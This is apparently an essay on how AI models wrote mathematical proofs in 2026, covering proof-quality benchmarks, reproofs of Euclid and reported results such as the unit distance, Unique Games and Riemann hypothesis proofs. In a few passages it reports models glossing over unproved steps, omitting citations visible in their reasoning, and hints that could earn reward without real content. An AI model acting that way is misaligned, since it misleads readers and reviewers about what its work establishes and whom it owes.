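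The instructions may be partly to blame. For the second batch, OpenAI told the model to work very hard and not to stop until it had a complete proof. Such instructions give a model little reason to flag a shaky step. ProofCouncil, which worked under different instructions, stated very clearly that its attempt at Problem 4 didn't establish the main result, and several other solutions noted gaps. Models can therefore mark where an argument is incomplete. Marking the difficult parts of a finished proof is a different skill, because the author has to remember what was hard, or at least guess what will be hard for someone else.

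### Scoring the writing by machine

Human referees can't read everything that every new model writes, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure proof quality automatically in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They gave 13 leading models 382 school-level competition problems and compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it with a complete justification.

The researchers use five measures. For conciseness, another model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the logic. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words is 3.5 times as long as it needs to be. A judge model decides which of two proofs needs less calculation and which is easier to follow. For diversity, the researchers collect four solutions from each model and measure how evenly these are spread across techniques. Adaptivity is whether a model can solve a problem with a technique the researchers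 choose from human solutions.

The comparisons yield ratings like those of chess players. If we ignore a correction for the order in which the judge sees the proofs, a model with rating *rₐ* beats one with rating *r_b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*rₐ* − *r_b*)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 73 per cent of the time. The models differed enormously in conciseness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1,973 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 165, because Gemini's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. They hardly differed in how easy their proofs were to follow, where even the top model would beat the bottom one only 65 per cent of the time.

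Adaptivity correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.89), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led on both. This is encouraging if understanding is a set of abilities, because a student who has memorised one solution can't usually produce another on request. The other four measures correlated with accuracy at only 0.2 to 0.4. Qwen3.5, for example, solved just 29 per cent of the problems but ranked fourth for avoiding calculation. The researchers noticed that it tended to look for an elegant idea in geometry, where most models tended to calculate. A model can evidently look for such ideas and still often fail to make them work.

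When the researchers included incorrect solutions in the comparison, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell. Many of the incorrect solutions were short, high-level arguments that looked elegant because they left out what made the problem hard. This is good evidence for Tao's argument that output can look satisfactory when it isn't. Anyone who rewards elegance without first checking correctness will reward many such proofs.

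Models can change their style on request, but their proofs can become less accurate as a result. A strong instruction to be brief raised the median conciseness rating by 1,114 points but lowered median accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped nontrivial steps or asserted them without proof. A good editor would shorten a proof by cutting the routine steps and keeping the hard ones. Some models lost much less accuracy than others, so this is a weakness of particular models and perhaps not of the whole approach.

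None of the five measures directly tests whether a proof explains its result. One example is the school-algebra proof that a product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. It is short, light on calculation and easy to follow, so it could do well on the first three measures, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is also fairly weak at mathematics. It solved only 41 per cent of the problems itself, and a proof that is easy for it may not be easy for people.

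### Euclid, proved again

Another way to study how models write proofs is to give them theorems that already have famous proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model saw only the statement and a list of what it could cite: the definitions, postulates, common notions (such as "things equal to the same thing are equal to each other") and earlier propositions. The researchers compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

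The study measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five propositions cited, so the overlap is 0.4. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between two runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.37 between one of those runs and Euclid.

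It isn't very surprising that a model's proofs resemble each other more than they resemble Euclid's. More interestingly, the researchers found the same general pattern when they compared different models. But Euclid was the only human author in the comparison, and proofs by two geometers working independently might also resemble each other less than one geometer's repeated attempts would.

The proofs differed from Euclid's mainly in what they cited. About 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. The earlier propositions it cited also tended to come from further back in the book than those Euclid cited. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". They suggest that people prove theorems partly to save themselves effort later, while a model can treat everything it is allowed to cite as equally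 available.

The percentages are misleading as evidence that the models lack insight. A mathematician who understands a subject normally relies on its main theorems, and Claude cited more theorems than Euclid did. Euclid's proofs contain 1,889 citations, about 1,640 of them to propositions. Claude's contain about 3,575 per run, about 2,150 of them to propositions. Claude's percentage is lower only because it also cited definitions and axioms nearly six times as often.

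The instructions probably account for some of this. They told the models to list every item they used, whereas Heath's text leaves many obvious ones unstated. About 68 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect, and its share of basic citations stayed between 42 and 48 per cent when the researchers changed how it could look up earlier results. This makes it unlikely that the models cited basic items only because they hadn't been prompted to use theorems. But a model that has to list everything it uses will still list definitions, whichever theorems it uses.

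The proofs that take a different approach from Euclid's are more revealing. They made up 27 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs, 7 per cent of Fable 5.1's and 35 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's, so the rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with newer models. The researchers' main example is Proposition 18 of Book V. In modern terms, it says that if *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, then (*a* + *b*)/*b* = (*c* + *d*)/*d*. We would just add 1 to both sides, but Euclid didn't treat ratios as numbers. By his definition, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is greater than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than *nd*.

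Euclid supposes that the proposition is false and uses three earlier propositions to derive a contradiction. Claude checked the proposition directly from the definition. Such a check can start by comparing *m*(*a* + *b*) with *nb*. If *n* is greater than *m*, subtracting *mb* from both leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*. We already know that these compare in the same way as *mc* and (*n* − *m*)*d*, and adding *md* to both of those gives *m*(*c* + *d*) and *nd*. If *n* is not greater than *m*, then *m*(*a* + *b*) is always larger than *nb*, and *m*(*c* + *d*) is always larger than *nd*.

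This is arguably the better explanation, because it shows that adding *b* to *a* only changes which multiple of *b* you compare it with. Euclid's proof by contradiction doesn't show this. It also assumes that a fourth magnitude in the right proportion always exists, which editors have long regarded as a gap. So building a proof from the ground up doesn't in itself show poor insight, and in a case like this it can reveal more than the standard proof.

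Rebuilding known tools inside a proof becomes a burden in longer arguments. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs averaged 568 words and Fable 5.1's 702, compared with 314 in Heath's translation of the *Elements*, though GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375. The extra items that a model cites also tend to depend on each other, so a reader has to track those connections too. In research mathematics, where citing one named theorem may replace a hundred pages of argument, a proof that rebuilds its tools would hide its one new step among many old ones. The *Elements* is too small and too elementary for us to judge from it how often models do this in research.

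### Asking for the idea by itself

Referees and judge models have such trouble scoring ideas because a full proof mixes the key idea with everything needed to make it work. It might be easier to ask for the idea alone. First Proof contributors already write down the strategy and novelty of the human proof before any system attempts the problem. Referees could ask each system for a similar statement and compare the two, giving credit for a different idea if it works. For Problem 3, a good answer would be a single sentence that names the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture.

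Developers could also use this to train models. The model would write a hint of at most, say, 30 words, and a weaker model would try to prove the theorem with and without it. If the weaker model succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 50 with it, the model that wrote it gets a large reward. "Colour the squares" would score very well on the chessboard puzzle, while an exhaustive search through two billion arrangements wouldn't fit into 30 words. A checker could mark the weaker model's proofs, so nobody would have to judge the hint directly.

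However, a hint can help a model without containing an idea, as the opening word "Alright" did in the experiment described earlier. A model trained to write useful hints might find many more words like that, so developers would have to test the hints on several unrelated models and eventually on people, who get no help from "Alright".

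## What new theorems have models proved, and did the proofs contain new ideas?

Every First Proof problem had a human proof of a few pages. In 2026 models also settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Some of those specialists have described which ideas in the proofs they did and didn't recognise.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős based the conjecture on a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so any point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65. If the grid is scaled so that this distance becomes one unit, *n* points have almost 8*n* such pairs. Using 65 × 17 instead doubles the number of pairs, and each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles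 it again. But each new prime requires a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better.

Sums of two squares are norms of Gaussian integers, as in Avigad's example. According to OpenAI, the model's proof starts from this familiar fact and moves to other algebraic number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions. Replacing *i* with √−2, as in the earlier example, is a small move of this kind. The model's move was far harder and relied on deep results already known in number theory.

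People contributed little to the discovery. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a colleague simply gave the model the problem, and it produced several pages of argument that experts found correct. The model's ε was about 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would have to be 2^(10³⁸) before *n*^(1+ε) was twice *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Nobody knows the true exponent, but it is at most 4/3.

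Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called this the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Aaronson says people might have missed the counterexample because most of them had tried to prove Erdős right, and because hardly any discrete geometers know enough algebraic number theory to find it. That makes the idea less mysterious, but the model still had to find the connection between the two subjects.

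Soon afterwards, Sawin and others applied the idea to a different problem, which concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members, which may be equal, of a finite set *A* of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in the 1970s that for any large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to |*A*|², or more exactly at least |*A*|^(2−o(1)). The new counterexample disproves this for real numbers, but the question remains open for whole numbers. Aaronson says that people did almost all the work but that the unit distance proof directly inspired them. So the model's proof contained an idea that others could reuse, though we don't know whether the model could have applied it to the new problem itself.

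### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²) is a polynomial map, and subtracting *x*² from the second number undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map with complex numbers is invertible near every point, then it is invertible as a whole. Such a map is invertible near every point exactly when its Jacobian determinant, a certain combination of its derivatives, is a constant other than 0.

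In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle. They note that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. If we write *w* for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

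*w*³*z* + *y*²*w*(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*xw*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can check this by hand, but the calculation doesn't explain why the map works. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must vanish. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust to meet those 1,329 conditions. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

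Someone soon explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation to need as few "miracles" as possible. His version replaces three-dimensional space with an equivalent three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space. Here is one way to choose that surface. Take a linear polynomial *L* = *at* + *b* and a quadratic *Q* = *pt*² + *qt* + *r*, which have five coefficients between them, and impose two conditions:

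*b*²*p* − *abq* + *a*²*r* = 1 and *aq* + *bp* = 1.

Three free numbers then describe all the remaining pairs. The second condition fixes the coefficient of *t*² in the product *LQ*, and the other three coefficients are the three polynomials in Alpöge's map, apart from two factors of 2.

So the map only multiplies two polynomials. To invert it, you have to recover *L* and *Q* from their product. The first condition keeps *L* and *Q* from sharing a root and stops you from doubling one while halving the other. If the product changes slightly, you can therefore follow each factor as it changes, which makes the map invertible near every point. But if you see only the product, you can't tell which of its roots belonged to *L*. The three points above correspond to three ways of writing the same polynomial:

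*t*² − 1/4 = 1 × (*t*² − 1/4) = (*t* − 1/2)(*t* + 1/2) = (−*t* − 1/2)(−*t* + 1/2).

This makes the 1,329 cancellations unsurprising. The published formula doesn't show whether Claude found the map by thinking about factorisation. If Tao is right about brute force, Claude must have had some way to narrow the search. But people supplied the public explanation of why the example works (the second of the five abilities) within days.

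### Navier–Stokes

In September OpenAI released a 166-page proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow must stay smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can, in theory, speed up without limit in a finite time.

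Stretching a vortex makes it spin faster, as a skater does when pulling in both arms. If a thin vortex doubles in length, its cross-section halves in area and its spin roughly doubles. Friction counteracts this by spreading the motion out, and it acts faster as the vortex gets thinner. According to Smithsonian Magazine, stretching outpaces friction in OpenAI's example, where a vortex spirals inward and is stretched long and thin. The magazine also reports that a group of AI agents produced the proof and that OpenAI checked it in Lean.

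The announcement started a dispute over how much credit belongs to people. Mathematicians had suspected vortex stretching for decades, so the general idea was theirs. The hard part was finding a flow in which stretching dominates and proving that it does. The complexity theorist William Gasarch cites press reports that put the project's cost at around 15 million dollars (Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). A project that large involves many choices about what to try and when to continue, and it's hard to tell how much of the thinking came from the people who ran it, the agents and the earlier literature. The result shows what a very large system can prove, but the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can think of by itself.

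### Winning many games at once

At the start of August OpenAI announced ten results, several of them in theoretical computer science. One concerns games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players, who cannot communicate, and then judges their answers together. If the players' best chance of winning one game is *p*, their best chance of winning *n* simultaneous copies can be greater than *p*ⁿ, as Uriel Feige showed with a simple game.

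Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. Each must name one of the two players and say which bit that player received. They win if they name the same player and both get the bit right. If they agree to name Alice, Bob has to guess her bit, so they win half the time, and no strategy does better. In two simultaneous copies, they name Alice in the first and Bob in the second. In both copies, Alice answers with the bit she received in the first, and Bob answers with the bit he received in the second. They win both copies if these two bits are equal and lose both otherwise, so they win both half the time. If they played the copies independently, they would win both at most a quarter of the time.

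In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that the chance of winning all *n* copies still shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Henry Yuen, a quantum information theorist, spent a couple of years of graduate school on the version in which the players share entangled particles, which lets them coordinate in ways that ordinary players can't. In 2016 he proved that the chance in this version shrinks at least polynomially. The model proved that it shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. For 10,000 copies, for example, 1/*n* is one in ten thousand, while 0.99ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

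Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his earlier paper left off. Proofs of this kind show that if the players won many copies of a game too often, they could use that strategy to win a single copy more often than is possible. To use it on a single copy, the players have to align their shares of a quantum state even though each sees only one of the two questions. The model's main step is choosing a "purification", which describes an uncertain quantum state as part of a larger, completely known state. There are many purifications, and the model chose one using the resolvent, a standard tool that takes a matrix *A* to the inverse of *A* − λ*I* for some number λ.

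The model found a key idea that an expert on this problem had missed for ten years. Yuen suspects that specialists in operator theory collectively know the techniques the proof uses. He thinks he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he doesn't know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning didn't help, because it goes from the statement of the problem to the resolvent in "a leap of intuition". Yuen then questioned ChatGPT for about an hour and found its answers frustrating. Neither the paper nor the conversation gave him the kind of understanding that Poincaré's readers want.

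A second August result concerns the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent needs roughly *n*² operations just to use all the entries, and for decades nobody could prove that it needs more. The model proved that it needs at least about *n*² log log *n*. This is a small gain, since log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4.3 when *n* is a million.

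Specialists disagreed about whether the proof contained a new idea. Two commenters on Aaronson's blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* said that the model had applied a method Walter Baur and Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s. One of them added that the paper explains classical techniques at length without proper credit. Aaronson asked why, in that case, such a famous bound had stayed at *n*² for so long. The critic had already granted that getting the method to work on the permanent took real effort, which seems a fair assessment. The result answers an old question but seems to add little to what researchers can do next.

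### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. The best known in theoretical computer science is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one allows only one value of the other. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are hours on a clock with five hours. One constraint says that *y* is one hour after *x*, another that *z* is one hour after *y*, and a third that *z* is three hours after *x*. You can satisfy any two of these but not all three. When some assignment satisfies every constraint, you can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. But if even 1 per cent of the constraints must fail, you don't know which ones to trust, and following a wrong one can give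 wrong values to all the variables after it.

Khot conjectured that if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold from puzzles in which at most 1 per cent can, and that the same is true for percentages still closer to 100 and 0. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One of the conjecture's many consequences concerns dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. An efficient method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than this method does.

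The proof has to be a reduction from a known hard problem to unique games. Such reductions usually rely on a code with a noise test. Suppose a player has to choose a number *i* from 1 to 100. In the long code, a standard choice, the player supplies a table that lists the *i*-th bit of every 100-bit string. To test the table, you take a random string, flip each bit with probability 1 per cent, and see whether the table's entry changes. If the table is correct, the entry changes 1 per cent of the time, because it depends only on the *i*-th bit. If the player cheats with a table that records whether the number of 1s is odd, the entry changes about 43 per cent of the time.

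The new proof uses a different code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read the paper on the evening of its release. In messages that appear in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she says it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction. She says the code is neither the long code nor its more compact relative, the short code.

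*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the proof in more detail. The proof introduces a large hidden alphabet. An honest player's answer comes from a hidden string through a decoding rule, and the test disturbs the hidden string at random. The rule is nonlinear, and the noise fits it so well that an honest answer rarely changes. But if a cheating player uses enough independent linear functions, which are built from odd-or-even counts like the one above, the same noise exposes them. The rest of the proof uses a theorem from earlier human work unchanged. Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed that work in 2018, proving a version of the conjecture with 50 per cent in place of 99.

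The model relied on a major human theorem and supplied the missing code. Xie classifies the code as new, meaning that a search found no precedent for it, though its parts are classical. This verdict is provisional, because an AI system did the search and the first reading of each paper. Moshkovitz's reaction is better evidence, since someone with her background would probably recognise a known code. Of the results described so far, this one comes closest to the fourth ability, forming new concepts. But the code was built to make one proof work, so it is not yet a concept like Euler's degree, and its value will depend on whether other proofs can use it.

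The paper explains its idea poorly. Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without AI help and thought many of its citations irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the new code was supposed to achieve, it combined claims from across the paper into reasonable statements. Gasarch reports that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better written version and got one. Models could evidently explain the proof better than the published paper did, at least when an expert asked. Moshkovitz still suspects there may be a proof with a more natural code.

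People were making progress on the problem too. When rumours of the proof spread in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

### Randomness and very little memory

Another October result is that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. That's enough to remember a few positions in the input, each of which takes 20 bits if the input has a million symbols. BPL is the same class for programs that may also toss coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. Coins seem useful when memory is this limited. For example, a program can test whether two points of a network are connected by wandering at random from one of them and remembering only where it is. By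 the theorem, every BPL program has a counterpart without coins that needs only a constant factor more memory.

The natural plan is to replace the coins with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a long sequence that a program with little memory can't distinguish from real coin tosses. You then run the program with every seed and take a majority vote. The program has to store the current seed as it goes through them, so the seed can have only about log *n* bits. Noam Nisan's well-known generator, from around 1990, needs about (log *n*)² bits, or 400 instead of 20 for a million symbols. Researchers worked on this gap for decades.

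Xie reports that the new proof doesn't use a generator. It treats the possible states of the program as points in a network and refines the network until no single step carries much weight. It then estimates the program's chance of success with samplers that all share one random string of about log *n* bits. The estimate requires nested calculations that would normally use up the memory, so the proof draws on catalytic computing, in which a program borrows memory that is full of other data and restores the data afterwards. Complexity theorists had shown in 2014 that borrowed memory can help even though it is already full.

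As Aaronson notes, nobody seriously doubted that L = BPL, so the proof is interesting for its method. Xie also classifies this method as new. That judgement is less secure than the one about unique games, because it relies on Xie's AI-assisted comparison with earlier work rather than the reaction of someone who had spent years on the problem.

### New tools and borrowed ones

Xie examined 38 groups of October papers, chosen because their problems were prominent. The papers often apply an established theorem in a field where Xie found no earlier use of it. For example, whether Thompson's group *F* is amenable is a famous question about infinite groups, and the proof that it is not uses a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least a fixed distance. Like the unit distance proof, this argument requires knowledge of two distant subjects and the judgement to see that one bears on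 the other.

Some of the work looks more original than it is because citations are missing. One paper about charged particles moving close to the speed of light uses an idea related to earlier work by Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim. Their work appears six times in the summary of the model's reasoning but never in the paper, so a reader who judged novelty from the paper alone would give the model too much credit. Readers can rarely check for such omissions because OpenAI released reasoning summaries for only ten of the problems.

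Xie found no new foundational theory that would reorganise a whole field, but at least one of the new tools has already been useful elsewhere. A lemma from a paper on circuits with three layers of gates shows, roughly, that fixing some inputs at random lets you replace a complicated formula with a combination of simpler ones, however many clauses the formula has. Within weeks, Xie used it to prove a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. As with the sumset problem, someone else extended the idea, which is what one expects when a proof contains a real insight.

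Gasarch jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, "as opposed to most mathematicians". He later says seriously that AI is combining known ideas, but that this is not a problem. The new code, as Moshkovitz describes it, is hard to call a combination of known ideas unless that includes building new objects from classical parts.

### Counterexamples and theorems

In August Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge, noticed that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved were settled by an example or counterexample (Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). This was true of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and of two of the August results, the first example of a non-sofic group (a group that finite arrangements can't approximate in a certain sense) and a colouring that showed certain Ramsey numbers to be much larger than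 many people expected. Models had also proved general theorems, but not at the same level.

Gowers doubted that models are especially good at proving statements that begin "there exists". Ivan Vinogradov's theorem has this form, since it says that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes, but nobody would call that number an example. He suggested that models succeed when a problem can be solved with wide knowledge and a very large number of attempts, as some searches for examples can. He thought people still had the advantage when success depended on what he calls a "nose", a sense of which approaches are worth pursuing. Models have little chance to learn this from published proofs, which leave out the wrong turns. In his own conversations with ChatGPT, he repeatedly got supposed reductions to a narrower problem that brought him no closer to a solution.

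The October release already looked different. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 per cent. Counting all the results is an incomplete test of Gowers's claim, because he was writing about the most celebrated ones. Xie's sample is closer to what he had in mind, and it has a similar share of counterexamples, at least seven of 38 main results.

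Unique Games and L = BPL are general theorems, but their proofs consist largely of constructions, namely a translation between problems and a way to simulate a program. Gowers points out that a statement about all objects can often become a statement about the existence of a recipe. A lower bound on computation is a better test, because it has to rule out every possible recipe. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute the permanent (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The best lower bound in August was barely above *n*².

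The next day OpenAI settled how fast matrices can be multiplied. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations. The school method shows that ω is at most 3, and Strassen lowered this bound to about 2.81 in the 1960s. OpenAI's October results included a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and in November its model proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been confident that the answer was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he says that the value shocked him less than the existence of any lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Together with the Riemann hypothesis, these results mean that Gowers's observation no longer describes the most celebrated AI proofs, and he had expected it to go out of date quickly.

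Gowers's explanation could still be partly right, since a model can also find a general theorem by trying a great many approaches. He named the 2016 solution of the cap set problem as a standard that would change his mind. That problem asks how many points you can choose in a grid with three positions in each of *n* directions before three of them must lie on a line, if lines may wrap around the edges. The solution was short, gave a far better bound than any before it, and used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying. Other mathematicians rushed to apply the method. The code in the Unique Games proof is surprising enough for this standard, but Gowers also wants a method that comes to seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, and Moshkovitz's first impression was of "alien craziness". That impression could change, as first impressions of the Jacobian map did within a day or two.

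### Failures that nobody announces

Companies announce the problems their models solve and usually say little about the rest. Aaronson made this point about the unit distance proof in May, when he supposed that the model had also failed on hundreds of other problems. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI said each of the ten results cost less than $2,000, but it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve (Willison, 2026, *1st August 2026*).

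For October, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems, or one in 17, which is a remarkable rate for open problems.

The problems the model solved are not a random sample of the 4,000. A model is more likely to succeed where known methods are almost enough, or where people had looked in the wrong direction, as with unit distances. A list of successes will therefore contain many clever combinations of known ideas, even if the model tries stranger approaches just as often. The failures might show where the model can't find the ideas it needs, but nobody outside OpenAI can study them.

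Selection also affects expert opinion, because a company decides whom to ask and what to show them. Gowers praised the unit distance proof in commentary that OpenAI had requested, and he later served on the group that advised it on the October release, though his August essay is hardly promotional. The opinions of Moshkovitz and Yuen are more useful here, because both had good reason to look for weaknesses in proofs that had overtaken their own work. They found many weaknesses in the writing, but neither recognised the main idea as one that they or their colleagues had already tried.

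Unreported failures matter most for claims about how often models have new ideas, and much less for the claim that models never have them. One new code is enough to refute the latter claim, however many other problems the model failed to solve.

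## Can a proof that nobody has read contain insight?

Moshkovitz and Yuen found OpenAI's proofs hard to follow, but they had papers to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of far more computer code than anyone could read. Mathematicians were confident within a day that it was correct, but two weeks later they were still working out which ideas it contains.

### What the hypothesis states

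The Riemann zeta function begins as a sum, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, builds up term by term:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When *s* is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler found that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes, although the sum is defined without reference to them.

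In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + ⋯ for complex numbers *s*. The sum converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend the function it defines smoothly to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

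These zeros control how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, while the standard estimate gives about 78,628. Each zero adds a wave to such errors, and if the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows roughly like *x*^β. Near 10²⁰, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the errors about a hundred times larger than zeros with real part 1/2 do.

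Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* gives their total length as 17,374,215 lines. Looking at one line per second without stopping would take 201 days. The code also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study, for example, the primes ending in 3.

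Alpöge added a four-page note but no readable proof. The note said that a full write-up had passed 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted three days later that this figure was a joke. The document had about 60,000 pages, and he had been making it longer because he found big numbers funny.

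Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions about AI-written Lean code, which the Lean and Mathlib communities used as their checklist. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes that Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis vetted by experts, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in this file is exactly Mathlib's, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on a raw export, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

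### Repeated roots and theta lifts

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument about a simpler problem. The problem is to count the pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*⁵ + 1 on a clock with *p* hours, where *p* is a large prime. Around 1940 André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis which implies that the number of pairs differs from *p* by at most 4√*p*. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary proof for equations like this one. He constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root 100 times, there are at most 12 solutions.

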